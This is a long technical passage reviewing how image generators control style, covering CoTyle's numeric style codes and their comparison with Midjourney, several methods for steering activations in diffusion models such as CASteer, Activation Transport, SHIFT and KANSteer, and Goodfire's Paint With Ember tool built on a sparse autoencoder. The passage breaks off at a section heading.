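Yang and colleagues' comparison is the most useful here because it tests several methods with the same references, prompts and seeds. The first two columns below cover 50 references and 20 prompts, and the last covers the test with unrelated subjects. CleanStyle is a filter that keeps the strongest component of the reference's keys and values and weakens the rest, especially early in generation.

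| Method | Text alignment | Style similarity (DINO) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 0.085 | 0.454 | 100% |
| InstantStyle | 0.229 | 0.354 | 36.4% |
| CleanStyle | 0.235 | 0.342 | 0% |
| SafeStyle | 0.236 | 0.432 | 0.8% |

The repairs improve text fidelity, and their main drawback is a loss of style similarity. IP-Adapter has the highest style similarity in the table, but copying inflates that score. The three repaired methods score almost the same on text fidelity, and the best score of any method in the test was only slightly higher, at 0.243. SafeStyle keeps much more of the style than the other two repairs, but its developers chose the references and ran the comparison.

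### Carrying the style into video

*FreeViS* (2025) applies the style of a reference image to a video in two stages. An extended version of InstantStyle first produces stylised still images, and a pretrained video model then uses them to restyle the whole clip. Any object that leaks from the reference into the stills could therefore spread through the video.

*TeleStyle* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds on Qwen-Image-Edit, an open image-editing transformer. The researchers trained it on sets of three pictures (content, style reference and stylised result) and added a video module to improve consistency over time. They claim the best results on style similarity, content consistency and aesthetic quality, but none of these directly measures whether the style stays steady between frames.

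*FreeViS* measures how steady a clip's style is by using the CSD encoder to compare the first frame with each later frame. This can reveal a watercolour that slowly turns into a photograph. A clip that stays in the wrong style throughout would also score well, so *FreeViS* separately compares the frames with the style reference.

Another common measure, CLIP-F, scores the similarity between frames' ordinary CLIP vectors, with a maximum of 1. In a comparison of text-guided methods in *DiT as Real-Time Rerenderer* (2026), an older system, Rerender-A-Video, scored 0.9883, which leaves little room to distinguish better methods. A video in which nothing moved would score 1. Because CLIP is biased towards subject matter, flickering brushwork may barely affect the score.

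## CoTyle, an open version of numeric style codes

The methods in the previous section all start from a picture, so they don't explain how a number alone, such as Midjourney's 762351716, can stand for a style. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) built CoTyle, an open system that uses numbers in this way, and describe it in *A Style is Worth One Code*. Most of them work at Beihang University or at Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the Kling video generator. They took the idea of style codes from Midjourney but had to design their own mechanism. The source code and weights are public, so anyone can trace the steps from a number to an image.

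CoTyle has three parts. A codebook reduces the style of a picture to a list of entries, an image model generates images in the style a list describes, and a small network generates new lists, using the style code as its random seed.

### A codebook for style

The codebook is a table of 1,024 vectors. To encode a picture, CoTyle resizes it to 392 × 392 pixels and passes it through the image encoder of a vision-language model, a model that processes both pictures and text. The encoder produces 196 vectors, one for each square of 28 × 28 pixels. CoTyle replaces each vector with an entry from the table, so the picture becomes a list of 196 entry numbers, or style tokens.

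Codebooks usually serve to rebuild a picture, so they preserve its content. Liu and colleagues wanted theirs to discard the content and keep the style. They trained it on pairs of pictures, some in the same style and some in different styles, with this loss for each pair:

loss = y(1 − s)² + (1 − y) · max(s − m, 0)²

Here y is 1 if the styles match and 0 if they differ, and m is a margin. The similarity s is the cosine between the first picture's vectors after they pass through the codebook and the second picture's vectors before they do. Suppose s is 0.7. If the styles match, the loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and training pushes s up. If they differ and m is 0.5, the loss is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04, and training pushes s down until it reaches 0.5, where the loss is zero.

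A second term keeps the new vectors close to the encoder's originals so that the image model can use them. Liu and colleagues tested both ideas by giving the finished system reference images and measuring the CSD score between each reference and its output. The score was 0.5791 with the full training, 0.4890 without the different-style pairs and 0.4102 without the second term.

According to the supplement to the conference version, *A Style is Worth One Code* (2026), the researchers generated 400,000 same-style training pairs with a recipe from *StyleMaster*, a method for controlling style in video, and got another 20,000 from a paid source. Annotators removed pairs whose styles did not match, and an automatic filter removed pairs with low CSD scores. The researchers also used CSD to compare CoTyle with Midjourney, so the comparison used a score that had helped select CoTyle's training data.

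### Style as part of the prompt

The image model is Qwen-Image, an open diffusion transformer. Its text encoder is a vision-language model, so it can take in a picture as well as text. CoTyle puts the 196 style vectors where the picture's features would go, so the transformer receives the style through the same channel as the prompt. Liu and colleagues trained the model on pairs of pictures, as Gao and colleagues did to prevent leakage. The model received the style tokens from one picture and had to produce the other from its caption. Liu and colleagues don't report a leakage rate.

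CoTyle feeds style in through the text channel, on the view that style is more than colour. A comparison version feeds the style tokens in beside the noisy image tokens instead. Given a round paper-cut as the reference, the comparison version picked up the red but missed the circular outline, while the text version picked up both. The text version also had a higher CSD score (0.5791 against 0.5306), but matched the prompt slightly less well (0.3230 against 0.3255).

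Gao and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They took StyleShot, a method that encodes the reference with a general image encoder, and trained it on FLUX with their own data. It scored 67.7 for style, compared with 76.2 for their model, which takes the reference as image tokens from the autoencoder. They suggest that the general encoder loses fine detail. The two experiments used different encoders, base models and style scores, so their results don't show which route is better. The text route may be better for shape and material, and the image route for brushwork.

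### From a number to a picture

The third part uses the architecture of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, but Liu and colleagues trained it from scratch on lists of style tokens instead of text. Given the start of a list, it scores each of the 1,024 entries as a possible next token.

In the instructions for the released software, Liu and colleagues use the code 1234567 with a prompt for a snake spirit made of crystal. The code only seeds a random number generator, which picks the first of the 196 tokens. The network scores the candidates for the next token, and the system picks one and repeats this until the list is complete. CoTyle then looks up the vectors for those tokens and passes them to the text encoder with the prompt, and Qwen-Image turns noise into a picture as usual. The noise has its own seed, 1024 in this example, so a user can change the composition while keeping the style.

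The paper is vague about how the system picks the later tokens, but they are presumably random too. If only the first were random and the system always took the highest-scoring entry after that, there could be at most 1,024 styles.

The system also adjusts the scores before each pick. When Liu and colleagues encoded a varied collection of pictures, they found that about 5–10% of the entries turned up far more often than the rest. Lists made only of these common entries gave images with no particular style, almost identical to what the model produced without any style tokens. CoTyle therefore multiplies the score of each entry i by a weight:

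w(i) = 1 if f(i) < τ

w(i) = e^(−k(f(i) − τ)) if f(i) ≥ τ

Here f(i) is the entry's frequency, τ is the threshold, and k sets how quickly the penalty grows. Suppose a common entry has a score of 4 and a rare one has a score of 2. Softmax makes the common entry e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the rare one. If w is 0.37 for the common entry, its score falls to 1.48 and it becomes 0.6 times as likely as the rare one. This method depends on common entries having positive scores, because the same weight would raise a score of −4 to −1.48 and make the entry more likely.

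Without this adjustment, most codes produced photorealistic images. Adding it raised the diversity score from 0.7488 to 0.7764 and the consistency score from 0.5301 to 0.6007, but lowered the match to the prompt from 0.3210 to 0.3119. Liu and colleagues write in their appendix that images made from the common entries alone "retain strong stylistic coherence". That is hard to reconcile with the images having no style, unless it means only that they all look alike.

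*CoTyle*, a public demonstration page run by Kuaishou's Kwai-Kolors team, accepts any code from 1 to 4,294,967,295 (2³² − 1). Nearby codes such as 1234567 and 1234568 have nothing in common, because they lead to unrelated random numbers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that finding an attractive style is a random search.

Users can blend two styles by taking some tokens from each style's list. An 80/20 blend takes about 157 tokens from one and 39 from the other. In the researchers' example pictures, choosing the tokens at random gave similar results to taking the first half of one list and the second half of the other. Token order seems to matter much less than which tokens are included.

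The demonstration page runs a faster version of CoTyle with somewhat lower image quality. According to the page, Kuaishou's KlingAI service will get a "more powerful closed-source version" built on the company's Kolors model instead of Qwen-Image. The name CoTyle therefore covers at least three systems, and customers can't judge the KlingAI version by the scores in the paper.

### The measured comparison with Midjourney

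Liu and colleagues compared CoTyle with Midjourney on four scores, all of which are better when higher:

| System | Consistency | Diversity | Match to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTyle | 0.6007 | 0.7764 | 0.3119 | 0.7173 |
| Midjourney | 0.4734 | 0.8088 | 0.3090 | 0.5948 |

The CoTyle evaluation used 500 random codes, with four images generated from each. Consistency is the CSD score between images that share a code. Diversity is 1 minus the CSD score between images with different codes. A CLIP score measures how well the images match the prompt, and a separate network rates image quality.

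By these scores, CoTyle is considerably more consistent than Midjourney and a little less diverse. But in the abstract of the conference version, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) call their images "more diverse and consistent" than those of existing methods. Midjourney is the only existing method whose diversity they measured, and it scored higher than CoTyle.

CoTyle may lead in consistency partly because its images are more alike in general. The similarity between images with different codes was 0.2236 for CoTyle (1 − 0.7764) and 0.1912 for Midjourney. Subtracting these from the consistency scores leaves 0.377 for CoTyle and 0.282 for Midjourney. This rough correction removes about a quarter of CoTyle's lead, reducing it from 0.127 to 0.095.

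The source of the Midjourney images is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues collected 500 by hand from Midjourney's website, but do not report how many codes these covered, which model and style versions produced them, or what style weight the customers had set. A low weight would make images with the same code look less alike, even if the code worked perfectly. The prompts matter too, because CSD scores depend partly on subject matter. In the same style, four portraits would probably score higher than a portrait, a cake, a staircase and a dog. A fair comparison would use the same prompts for both systems, with Midjourney's settings fixed and recorded.

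Without down-weighting of common entries, CoTyle produced mostly photorealistic images and scored lower on consistency, which suggests another explanation for Midjourney's score. A set of plain photographs is arguably consistent in style, but CSD seems to give higher scores to images with a strong, unusual look. If Midjourney's customers tend to use subtler styles, that alone would lower its score.

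In the art collection that Frochte tested, two works by Raphael typically had a CSD score of 0.34, and two by the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai 0.48. Midjourney's 0.47 is therefore about as high as the typical score between two works by one real painter, though painters also change their style over a career. Frochte recommends correcting CSD for how crowded each part of the style space is. When Frochte scored works against an artist's whole collection, this correction reduced the number of artists who scored closer to another artist than to themselves from 15 to 4 of 91. The correction needs no new training, so Liu and colleagues could apply it to their existing images.

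Generated images may be harder for CSD than paintings. Gao and colleagues tested CSD on 76,800 images that FLUX made in 2,400 styles, and the nearest image by CSD had the right style only 14% of the time. Their own encoder reached 23%, partly because FLUX did not render each style consistently.

The conference supplement to *A Style is Worth One Code* adds some evidence that does not depend on CSD. Thirty-five volunteers rated sets of images on a three-point scale and chose which system's images they preferred. They rated CoTyle higher for consistency and aesthetics and slightly lower for diversity, and a GPT model produced the same pattern. The supplement shows these results in a chart without exact figures. The volunteers' ratings make it less likely that CoTyle's lead is a quirk of CSD, but they don't solve the sampling problem if the Midjourney images came from the same collection.

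Liu and colleagues could run every system themselves when they tested with reference images instead of codes. In that test, CoTyle scored 0.5791 for style, only slightly above its closest rival, InstantStyle, at 0.5753.

### Making a code from a user's own picture

StyleCodes, an open system from 2024, lets users turn a picture of their own into a code, which Midjourney does not allow. An image encoder summarises the picture, and a small network compresses the summary to 20 numbers. The system rounds each number and writes it as one of 64 symbols, giving a 20-symbol code. When someone uses the code, a second network expands it and adds the result to the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights stay fixed.

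A StyleCodes code is a compressed description of a picture's style, whereas a CoTyle code is only a seed. At 6 bits per symbol, a StyleCodes description has 120 bits, compared with 32 bits in a CoTyle code. StyleCodes also adds a digit that Midjourney's codes lack, which gives the version of the encoder that made the code.

The only evidence for StyleCodes is example images. Its developers claim little loss of quality compared with using the image directly, but they give no scores. They acknowledge that the range of results was too narrow. They trained it on 35,000 examples made with InstantStyle, so it may have learned that method's faults.

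CoTyle can't turn an upload into one of its ordinary codes either. There are 2¹⁹⁶⁰ possible lists of 196 tokens and only about 2³² codes, so almost no upload has a code. Kuaishou could store the upload's list and assign it a new number. Midjourney might be able to do the same, so its rule about uploads could be a product decision rather than a consequence of the mechanism.

### What a reconstruction shows about a closed product

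CoTyle shows that a short number can select a consistent style without containing any information about it, so a company does not need to store a reference image or a trained add-on for every code. Midjourney may use a different mechanism. Liu and colleagues set out to reproduce what Midjourney's customers can see, so the resemblance between the two systems is not independent evidence that they work the same way internally.

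Midjourney could instead keep a table of style vectors and look each one up by number, or the code could map to a single random point in a continuous space of styles, without tokens or a second network. In each case, the style could then enter the image model through the text encoder, through extra attention layers or as a steering vector.

Much of what is known about Midjourney fits all of these designs. For example, some of its style versions accept images but not codes. This would happen in a system like CoTyle if the company updated the codebook without training a new network to generate lists for it, or in a lookup table if the company had not filled in the table for that version. Even the range of about 4.3 billion codes that users report is weak evidence for any one design, because it is the standard range for a 32-bit seed.

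Midjourney's Style Creator gives better evidence, which favors stored styles over seeds. Its codes reportedly fail when altered, whereas CoTyle accepts every number in its range. Customers also refine a style over several rounds, which would not work with CoTyle because changing the number gives an unrelated style. Midjourney's older, random codes may still be seeds.

Outsiders could learn more by trying the same older codes in several style versions. If Midjourney used each code as a seed and retrained the network that interprets it, a code's new style should resemble its old style no more than it resembles any other. A recognisable similarity between the two would count against that explanation and fit a table of stored styles better, though Midjourney could also have kept the old network and changed only the image model. Testers could also enter a few hundred arbitrary numbers. A plain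 seed would be unlikely if some returned errors, but a seed or a random point would remain possible if none did. They could also try consecutive numbers, since similar styles from neighbouring codes would suggest that the number contains coordinates.

Such tests can rule out designs, but two different designs could still produce the same images for every code. Outsiders would need a technical description from Midjourney or access to the software to identify the design in use.

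## Steering vectors in open image models

Researchers have published complete methods for using steering vectors in open models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, but whether Midjourney uses them is conjecture. The usual method needs no reference image and no training of the generator.

### Building and adding a vector

A researcher starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the style, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". The model runs on both, and the researcher records the activations at a chosen layer. Averaging over all the pairs gives one mean for the prompts with the style and another for those without it. The steering vector is the difference between them:

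v = mean(with style) − mean(without style)

A single pair tends to give a poor vector, because the two images also differ in ways unrelated to style. The cyberpunk elephant may face the other way or stand closer to the camera. With many pairs of images showing elephants, horses and castles, these accidental differences largely cancel out, leaving the style difference that the pairs share. Using the same seed for both images in a pair also helps.

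Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the mean is (4, 1) with the style and (1, 2) without it. Then v = (4 − 1, 1 − 2) = (3, −1). A new prompt that doesn't mention the style produces the activation h = (2, 2), and the researcher adds the vector, multiplied by the steering strength α:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 0.5, h′ = (2, 2) + (1.5, −0.5) = (3.5, 1.5). The rest of the network then runs as usual on the changed activation. In practice, researchers make this change at many layers and during most or all generation steps, often with a separate vector for each layer. Subtracting v instead of adding it pushes the image away from the style.

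Some implementations then scale the result back to the activation's original length, so that only its direction changes. In the example, (3.5, 1.5) becomes about (2.6, 1.1). This keeps activations at a size that later layers can handle, but equal increases in strength have smaller and smaller effects. The first 0.5 turns the activation by 22 degrees, the next 0.5 by 12 degrees and the next by 7.

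Because these vectors come from prompts, they can contain only what words already evoke in the model. A style reference can pass on a look that has no name, whereas a "watercolour" vector holds the model's average response to the word "watercolour". The benefit is control over the amount of the style. (Researchers can also get vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to separate activations into distinct features.)

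### CASteer and the cross-attention layers

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) steers the outputs of the cross-attention layers, where the text affects the image. It averages each output over all the image patches before taking the difference, so the vector describes a concept but not its position. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it computes a vector for every layer at every step. For SDXL and SANA, a newer diffusion transformer, it computes one vector per layer on a faster version of the model and uses these vectors in the full version.

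CASteer also sets the strength separately for each patch. To remove a concept, it measures how much of the concept a patch contains by taking the dot product of the patch's activation h with v, after scaling v to length one. It then subtracts v in proportion:

h′ = h − max(β(h · v), 0) · v

If the dot product is negative, the patch stays as it is. Gaintseva and colleagues set β to 2. For example, if v is again the direction of (3, −1) and a patch has h = (2, 2), β = 1 would give (0.8, 2.4), whose dot product with v is zero. β = 2 gives (−0.4, 2.8), whose dot product with v is the negative of the original. A patch with the activation (1, 4) has a negative dot product, so it doesn't change. In principle, this lets CASteer remove a cartoon character from a street scene without altering the street.

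Gaintseva and colleagues mainly measured removal, although "baroque style" is one of their examples. They used CASteer to erase the cartoon dog Snoopy with 50 prompt pairs, then checked the effect on related characters. Two other methods, ESD and Receler, also erased Snoopy well but did more damage to Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob. A third, SPM, left the other characters almost intact but removed less of Snoopy. CASteer could also remove Mickey Mouse when the prompt said only "a mouse from Disneyland", which SPM failed to do. This shows an advantage of working on activations, because a filter that looks for the word "Mickey" would miss that prompt.

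The conference abstract of *CASteer* describes removing concepts from images, as well as adding absent concepts and interpolating between attributes. The measurements of Snoopy don't show how well CASteer adds a style.

*Attribute Vector Steering in Stable Diffusion*, a hands-on guide from August 2025, applies CASteer to SDXL with 20 prompt pairs and 20 generation steps. Its vectors turned a castle metallic and gave Batman and a labrador an anime look. Raising the strength made the labrador more like anime but also changed its posture, so the strength setting did not control style alone. Leaving the first two steps unsteered kept more of the original composition. When steering started halfway through, the style barely appeared even at high strengths. The guide shows only a handful of pictures from a single seed, but the problem they show also appears in larger tests.

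### Activation Transport and a strength from 0 to 1

Adding v moves every activation by the same amount. If a style also changes how widely the activations vary, the shifted values will have the right average but the wrong spread. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, match both. Their method, Activation Transport, treats each number in the activations separately and fits a straight-line map:

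T(a) = ωa + b

To find ω and b, it separately sorts the values recorded with and without the style, pairs them by rank, and finds the line that best fits the pairs. Suppose one number takes the values 1, 2 and 3 without the style and 4, 6 and 8 with it. The means are 2 and 6, so a mean shift adds 4 and gives 5, 6 and 7. The fitted map is T(a) = 2a + 2, which gives exactly 4, 6 and 8.

The strength λ sets how far to go from the original value to the mapped one:

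a′ = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

At λ = 0 the activations don't change, and at λ = 1 they move fully into the range recorded with the style. For example, if an activation of 1 becomes 4 at λ = 1, it becomes 2.5 at λ = 0.5. If ω is 1, the formula reduces to a + λb, which is ordinary mean-difference steering. Rodríguez and colleagues also test this version, which they call Mean-AcT.

The method fits the layers in order, running the model with the first layer's map in place before fitting the second. Otherwise the second map would correct for a change that the first had already passed on, and the style would be added twice.

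The image tests used 2,048 photo captions from the COCO collection, and a language model wrote tags for six styles: anime, art nouveau, cyberpunk, impressionism, sketch and watercolour. The captions with and without tags served as the prompt pairs. Fast, four-step versions of SDXL and FLUX.1 then generated images from 512 other captions at various steering strengths. CLIP detected the style by choosing between two descriptions of each image, "A picture of a {style}" and "A picture of something".

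On SDXL, CLIP assigned about 12% of images to the style without steering and about 95% at λ = 1. The steered images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. Some of the loss may come from the style itself, since the caption doesn't mention it.

The main baseline was ITI-C, a method from language models that pushes activations across the boundary a simple classifier draws between the two sets. It also produced the styles, but its best strength was 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX, while Activation Transport worked best at λ = 1 on both. This is a practical advantage for users, because λ = 1 shifts activations as far as adding the tags to the prompt would. Rodríguez and colleagues also say that ITI-C exaggerated the styles and distorted the content, but they base this on example images.

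The same method can remove objects. Image models often draw things they are told to leave out, such as a pink elephant. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps from prompts with the elephant to prompts without it, and in their example the elephant gradually disappeared as λ rose. With ITI-C, removing an unwanted object required an intervention so strong that the rest of the picture lost its content too.

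### SHIFT and the text side of FLUX.1

FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers for CASteer to steer. In its first 19 blocks, the text and image tokens keep separate activations but attend to one another. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the text tokens as they leave each of these blocks, as well as the single vector that summarises the whole prompt. The elephant and its cyberpunk counterpart come from this paper. The method uses 20 pairs for a style, and building the style's vectors takes about eight minutes on one graphics processor.

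Konovalova and colleagues steer a block's output because it includes both the block's input and the update the block adds to it. Suppose that for one number the plain prompt has an input of 2 and an update of 1, so the output is 3, while the cyberpunk prompt has an input of 5 and an update of 3, so the output is 8. Correcting only the update gives 2 + 3 = 5, which is still 3 short. Adding the full difference between the outputs gives 3 + 5 = 8. In practice the match is not exact, because SHIFT averages the differences over many pairs, scales them to length one and sets the strength separately. Steering the output still worked better in their tests. Steering the attention results inside the block removed Snoopy about equally well but changed images of Pikachu and dogs more.

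SHIFT multiplies its steering strength by the cosine between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the concept. For styles, a cosine below 0.2 counts as zero and anything above 0.5 counts as 0.5. A prompt with a cosine of 0.15 to "Van Gogh" therefore gets no steering at the text tokens. Many artists' styles lie close together in CLIP, so without the lower threshold, a vector against Van Gogh's style might also weaken Rembrandt's. A second factor depends on a small classifier that estimates whether the concept is still present in the activations. This design suits removing concepts, but adding cyberpunk to a prompt that doesn't mention it would presumably require turning off this scaling by cosine, because a prompt for a plain elephant may score below the threshold.

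Konovalova and colleagues tested style removal with two artists, Vincent van Gogh and the contemporary painter Kelly McKernan. They used GPT-4o to classify whether each image was in a given artist's style. A good method yields a low percentage of matches for the target artist and a high percentage for the others. UCE edits the model's weights with a formula, and ESD retrains them.

| Model and method | Van Gogh | Other older artists | McKernan | Other modern styles |
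|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, unchanged | 80.0% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 85.8% |
| UCE | 23.3% | 75.4% | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| SHIFT | 20.0% | 81.3% | 30.0% | 75.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev, unchanged | 68.3% | 79.6% | 88.3% | 81.3% |
| ESD | 20.0% | 63.8% | 68.3% | 67.1% |
| SHIFT | 10.0% | 76.3% | 31.7% | 68.3% |

SHIFT's advantage is clearest for McKernan, whose style stayed recognisable in most images under the other two methods. For Van Gogh on FLUX.1-schnell, the fast version of the model, SHIFT's lead over UCE is small. The percentages for the target artists are consistent with 60 test images per artist, which would make the difference between 20.0% and 23.3% only two images. Removing McKernan's style also cut recognition of the other modern styles by 10 to 13 percentage points.

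Vectors computed on one version of the model also work on another. On FLUX.1-dev, the slower version, vectors computed on FLUX.1-schnell lowered recognition of Van Gogh to 20.0%, compared with 10.0% for vectors from FLUX.1-dev itself. Recognition of McKernan was the same with both sets of vectors.

Attributes were harder to remove cleanly. Konovalova and colleagues tried to remove glasses, hats and smiles, and two people who didn't know which images were steered checked whether the attribute was still there. At the highest strength tested, glasses remained in 52% of images, compared with 93% without steering. Across the three attributes, LPIPS (a measure of visual difference) outside the target area rose from 0.273 at the lowest strength to 0.535 at the highest, so the background and pose also changed a good deal. For adding a smile, or turning an old person into a young one, Konovalova and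 colleagues show pictures but no measurements.

SHIFT also gives the clearest evidence on timing. FLUX.1-schnell takes four steps, and steering only the first two removed Snoopy about as well as steering all four. The CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 28.0 to 18.8, compared with 18.7 for the full schedule. Steering only the last two steps left it at 26.5, the same score as steering the prompt summary alone. This agrees with the guide to CASteer, where starting halfway was too late. But the early steps also determine the layout, as Dong and colleagues found with reference images, so steering early enough to have an effect is likely to change the layout too.

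### Average style scores rise steadily

All these methods have a strength setting, and raising it steadily increases the style on average. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, tested this on FLUX.1-schnell with the setup that Rodríguez and colleagues had used, including the 512 captions and the CLIP classifier. As they raised the strength from 0 to 1, the scores for cyberpunk and steampunk rose without dropping at any point.

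Their own method treats the model's layers like moments in time and borrows from the theory of automatic control. They show that adding a mean difference is a form of proportional control, in which the correction depends only on the current gap between the activations and the target. A heater that works this way leaves the room slightly too cold, because at exactly the right temperature it would give no heat. Engineers deal with this by adding a term for accumulated past error and another for how fast the error is changing. Nguyen and colleagues do the same:

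u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

Here r(k) is the mean difference at layer k, u(k) is the new steering vector, and the three K values weight its terms. Suppose the mean difference is 4, 3 and 2.5 at three successive layers, and the weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. At the third layer, u = 2.5 + 0.1 × 7 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 3.175, whereas ordinary steering would use 2.5.

At strengths between 0.4 and 0.8, the new vectors gave more style than Mean-AcT but slightly lower CLIP scores for the original caption. In the worked example, the controller steers more strongly at the same setting, and stronger steering would produce both results. Comparing the methods at equal CLIP scores would show whether the new vectors give a better trade-off between style and matching the caption.

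Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, make that kind of comparison for a different sort of steering. They train a small module that reads the prompt and adjusts the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5, mostly in the later steps. A single number sets the strength of the adjustment. They measure style as the increase in CLIP similarity to a set of reference artworks. Across art nouveau, impressionism, Renaissance painting and ukiyo-e, more strength always meant more style and less similarity to the unsteered image. At about the same similarity to the unsteered image, their method gave 33–80% more style than a LoRA, whose style score fell at high settings. A single fixed direction extracted from the module's adjustments gave about 69% as much style as the module itself.

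For art nouveau, the style score rose with s, but unevenly. It was 0.0125 at s = 0.5, 0.0240 at s = 1.0 and 0.0449 at s = 1.5. The last half-unit increase in s added almost twice as much to the score as either of the first two.

### Single images can stay put and then jump

Butt and colleagues found that the activations for intermediate states don't lie on the straight line between two states. In October 2026 they introduced KANSteer, which replaces that line with a curve. For each attribute, they use one seed to generate five ordered states, such as sobbing, frowning, neutral, smiling and laughing.

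A linear vector can miss intermediate states, as a two-dimensional example shows. If straight hair is at (0, 0), coily hair at (4, 0) and wavy hair at (2, 2), a linear vector from straight to coily can reach points such as (1, 0) and (2, 0), but at any strength it stays at least 2 away from wavy hair. Butt and colleagues measure this gap as the part of the movement to the intermediate state that lies off the line, relative to the whole movement. In the example, this is 2 / 2.83, or about 0.71. In FLUX.1 it was above 0.4 for every intermediate state and usually above 0.7, which they interpret as at most 30% of the movement lying along the line. That is correct if the measure uses squared lengths. If it uses plain lengths, as in the example, a value of 0.7 would mean that the movement along the line is still about 71% as long as the whole movement.

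KANSteer learns a position z for each activation and a curve γ(z) that passes near the observed states. To steer by α, it moves along the curve and adds the difference:

h′ = h + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

In the sketch, the curve could run through (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 0) at z = 0, 1 and 2. If the starting point is straight hair, the first unit of strength adds (2, 2) and the second adds (2, −2). If the curve were a straight line, every unit would add the same vector, as in ordinary steering. The method is named after Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which it uses to learn a separate function of z for each of the 3,072 numbers in an activation. Butt and colleagues fitted the curves on 800 seeds and tested them on 600 others.

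The evaluation used two main scores. Directional CLIP compares the change in the image with the change in the prompt, and higher is better. FID compares the steered images as a group with images that FLUX.1 made from prompts naming each state, and lower is better.

| Model | Directional CLIP, linear | Directional CLIP, KANSteer | FID, linear | FID, KANSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
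| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |

Butt and colleagues fitted the curves only once, on the one-step model, so the gains on the other two models required no refitting. The curve also worked better than the linear vector outside the range it was fitted on. After fitting on straight to wavy hair, it could still produce curly and coily hair, while the linear vector produced artefacts.

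KANSteer did not always outperform the linear vector. In the one-step test on an oak tree through the seasons, the linear vector had the better directional CLIP score for summer and autumn, and changed the image less in every season after spring. On the one-step model, KANSteer's curve still left 47% of the movement between internal states unexplained, compared with 62% for the best line.

The claim most relevant to a slider is that linear steering keeps the original state as the strength increases, then jumps. In the example sweeps, hair stays straight and suddenly curls, and a young face suddenly becomes old. The evidence for these jumps comes from the pictures, because the scores in the table do not test for them directly. For each state, Butt and colleagues chose the strength that matched it best and scored the image at that strength. The scores therefore show how close each method can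 get to wavy hair, but not how abruptly the image changes on the way.

### How both findings can hold

The share of images showing a style can rise steadily even if every image changes suddenly. Suppose 100 images each switch from plain to cyberpunk at a single strength, and these switching points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a strength of 0.3, 30 images have switched, and at 0.4, 40 have. The share rises in a straight line, although no image is ever partly cyberpunk. Rodríguez and colleagues report this kind of share. A classifier that sorts images into "style" and "no style" would produce the same result if each image changed gradually and crossed the classifier's boundary at a different strength.

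Activation Transport and the feedback controller fit a separate shift for each of many layers, while KANSteer and its linear baseline learn from block 18 alone. Some of the jumping may come from relying on one direction taken from a single block.

The studies also tested different attributes. None of the ten in KANSteer's results is an art style. Wavy hair has its own shape and isn't a weak version of coily hair, but a faint watercolour effect may be much closer to a weak version of a strong one. If so, a straight line would work better for it. The published sweeps from Rodríguez and colleagues and from Nguyen and colleagues are consistent with this, since the cyberpunk look builds up gradually in a single picture. But both groups chose their examples, as did Butt and colleagues.

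Researchers could test whether a style appears gradually or suddenly by following individual seeds. They could generate an image from each seed at 21 evenly spaced strengths from 0 to 1 and measure the difference between neighbouring images. If the change were even, each of the 20 steps would account for about 5% of the total. If one step accounted for 60%, the image would have jumped, even if the average over hundreds of images changed smoothly.

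If an image changes gradually, but mostly between strengths of 0.60 and 0.65, a developer building a slider can spread that range over more of the slider's length. If steering in a straight line skips the intermediate states, as Butt and colleagues found for hair, spreading out the range won't produce them, and the slider has to follow a curve instead.

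## Paint With Ember, a public demonstration built on a model's internal features

Most steering vectors stay in research code, but in 2025 Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, let the public use them through a paint program called Paint With Ember. The program replaces the usual prompt box with a canvas. A user can paint a dog in one corner and a tree in another, and the program writes both concepts into the activations of SDXL-Turbo as the model generates the picture. Goodfire's announcement, *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, describes most of the steps between a brush stroke and the final image.

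### Splitting activations into features

SDXL-Turbo is a fast version of SDXL that generates an image in one to four steps, so the picture can change almost as soon as the user paints. Goodfire's tool works in a single early block of SDXL-Turbo's U-Net, down.2.1, which largely determines what appears in the foreground and background. At this block, the model represents the picture as a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each with an activation of 1,280 numbers. In a 512 × 512 image, each patch covers 32 × 32 pixels.

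The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a long list:

x ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z₁₀₂₄₀f₁₀₂₄₀

Here x is the activation and b is a fixed offset. Each f is a feature, a vector of 1,280 numbers, and each z measures how strongly that feature is present. The SAE's encoder computes the z values and sets all but the largest few to zero, and its decoder adds up the features that remain. Training adjusts the SAE to bring its output close to the original activation.

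Goodfire's SAE has 10,240 features and uses about ten per patch on average. The number can be higher for a detailed patch and lower for a patch of plain sky.

A researcher has to choose a concept before computing a mean-difference vector, but an SAE finds features without a concept chosen in advance. Goodfire found features for Munch's *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo and the Oval Office. Other features represent actions, such as putting one's hands on one's face in distress. When a user paints that feature onto a monkey, the image shows the monkey's own paws on its face rather than human hands. Each feature can serve as a steering vector, because adding it to a patch's activation should make what it represents appear in that part of the picture.

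### Grouping features into paints

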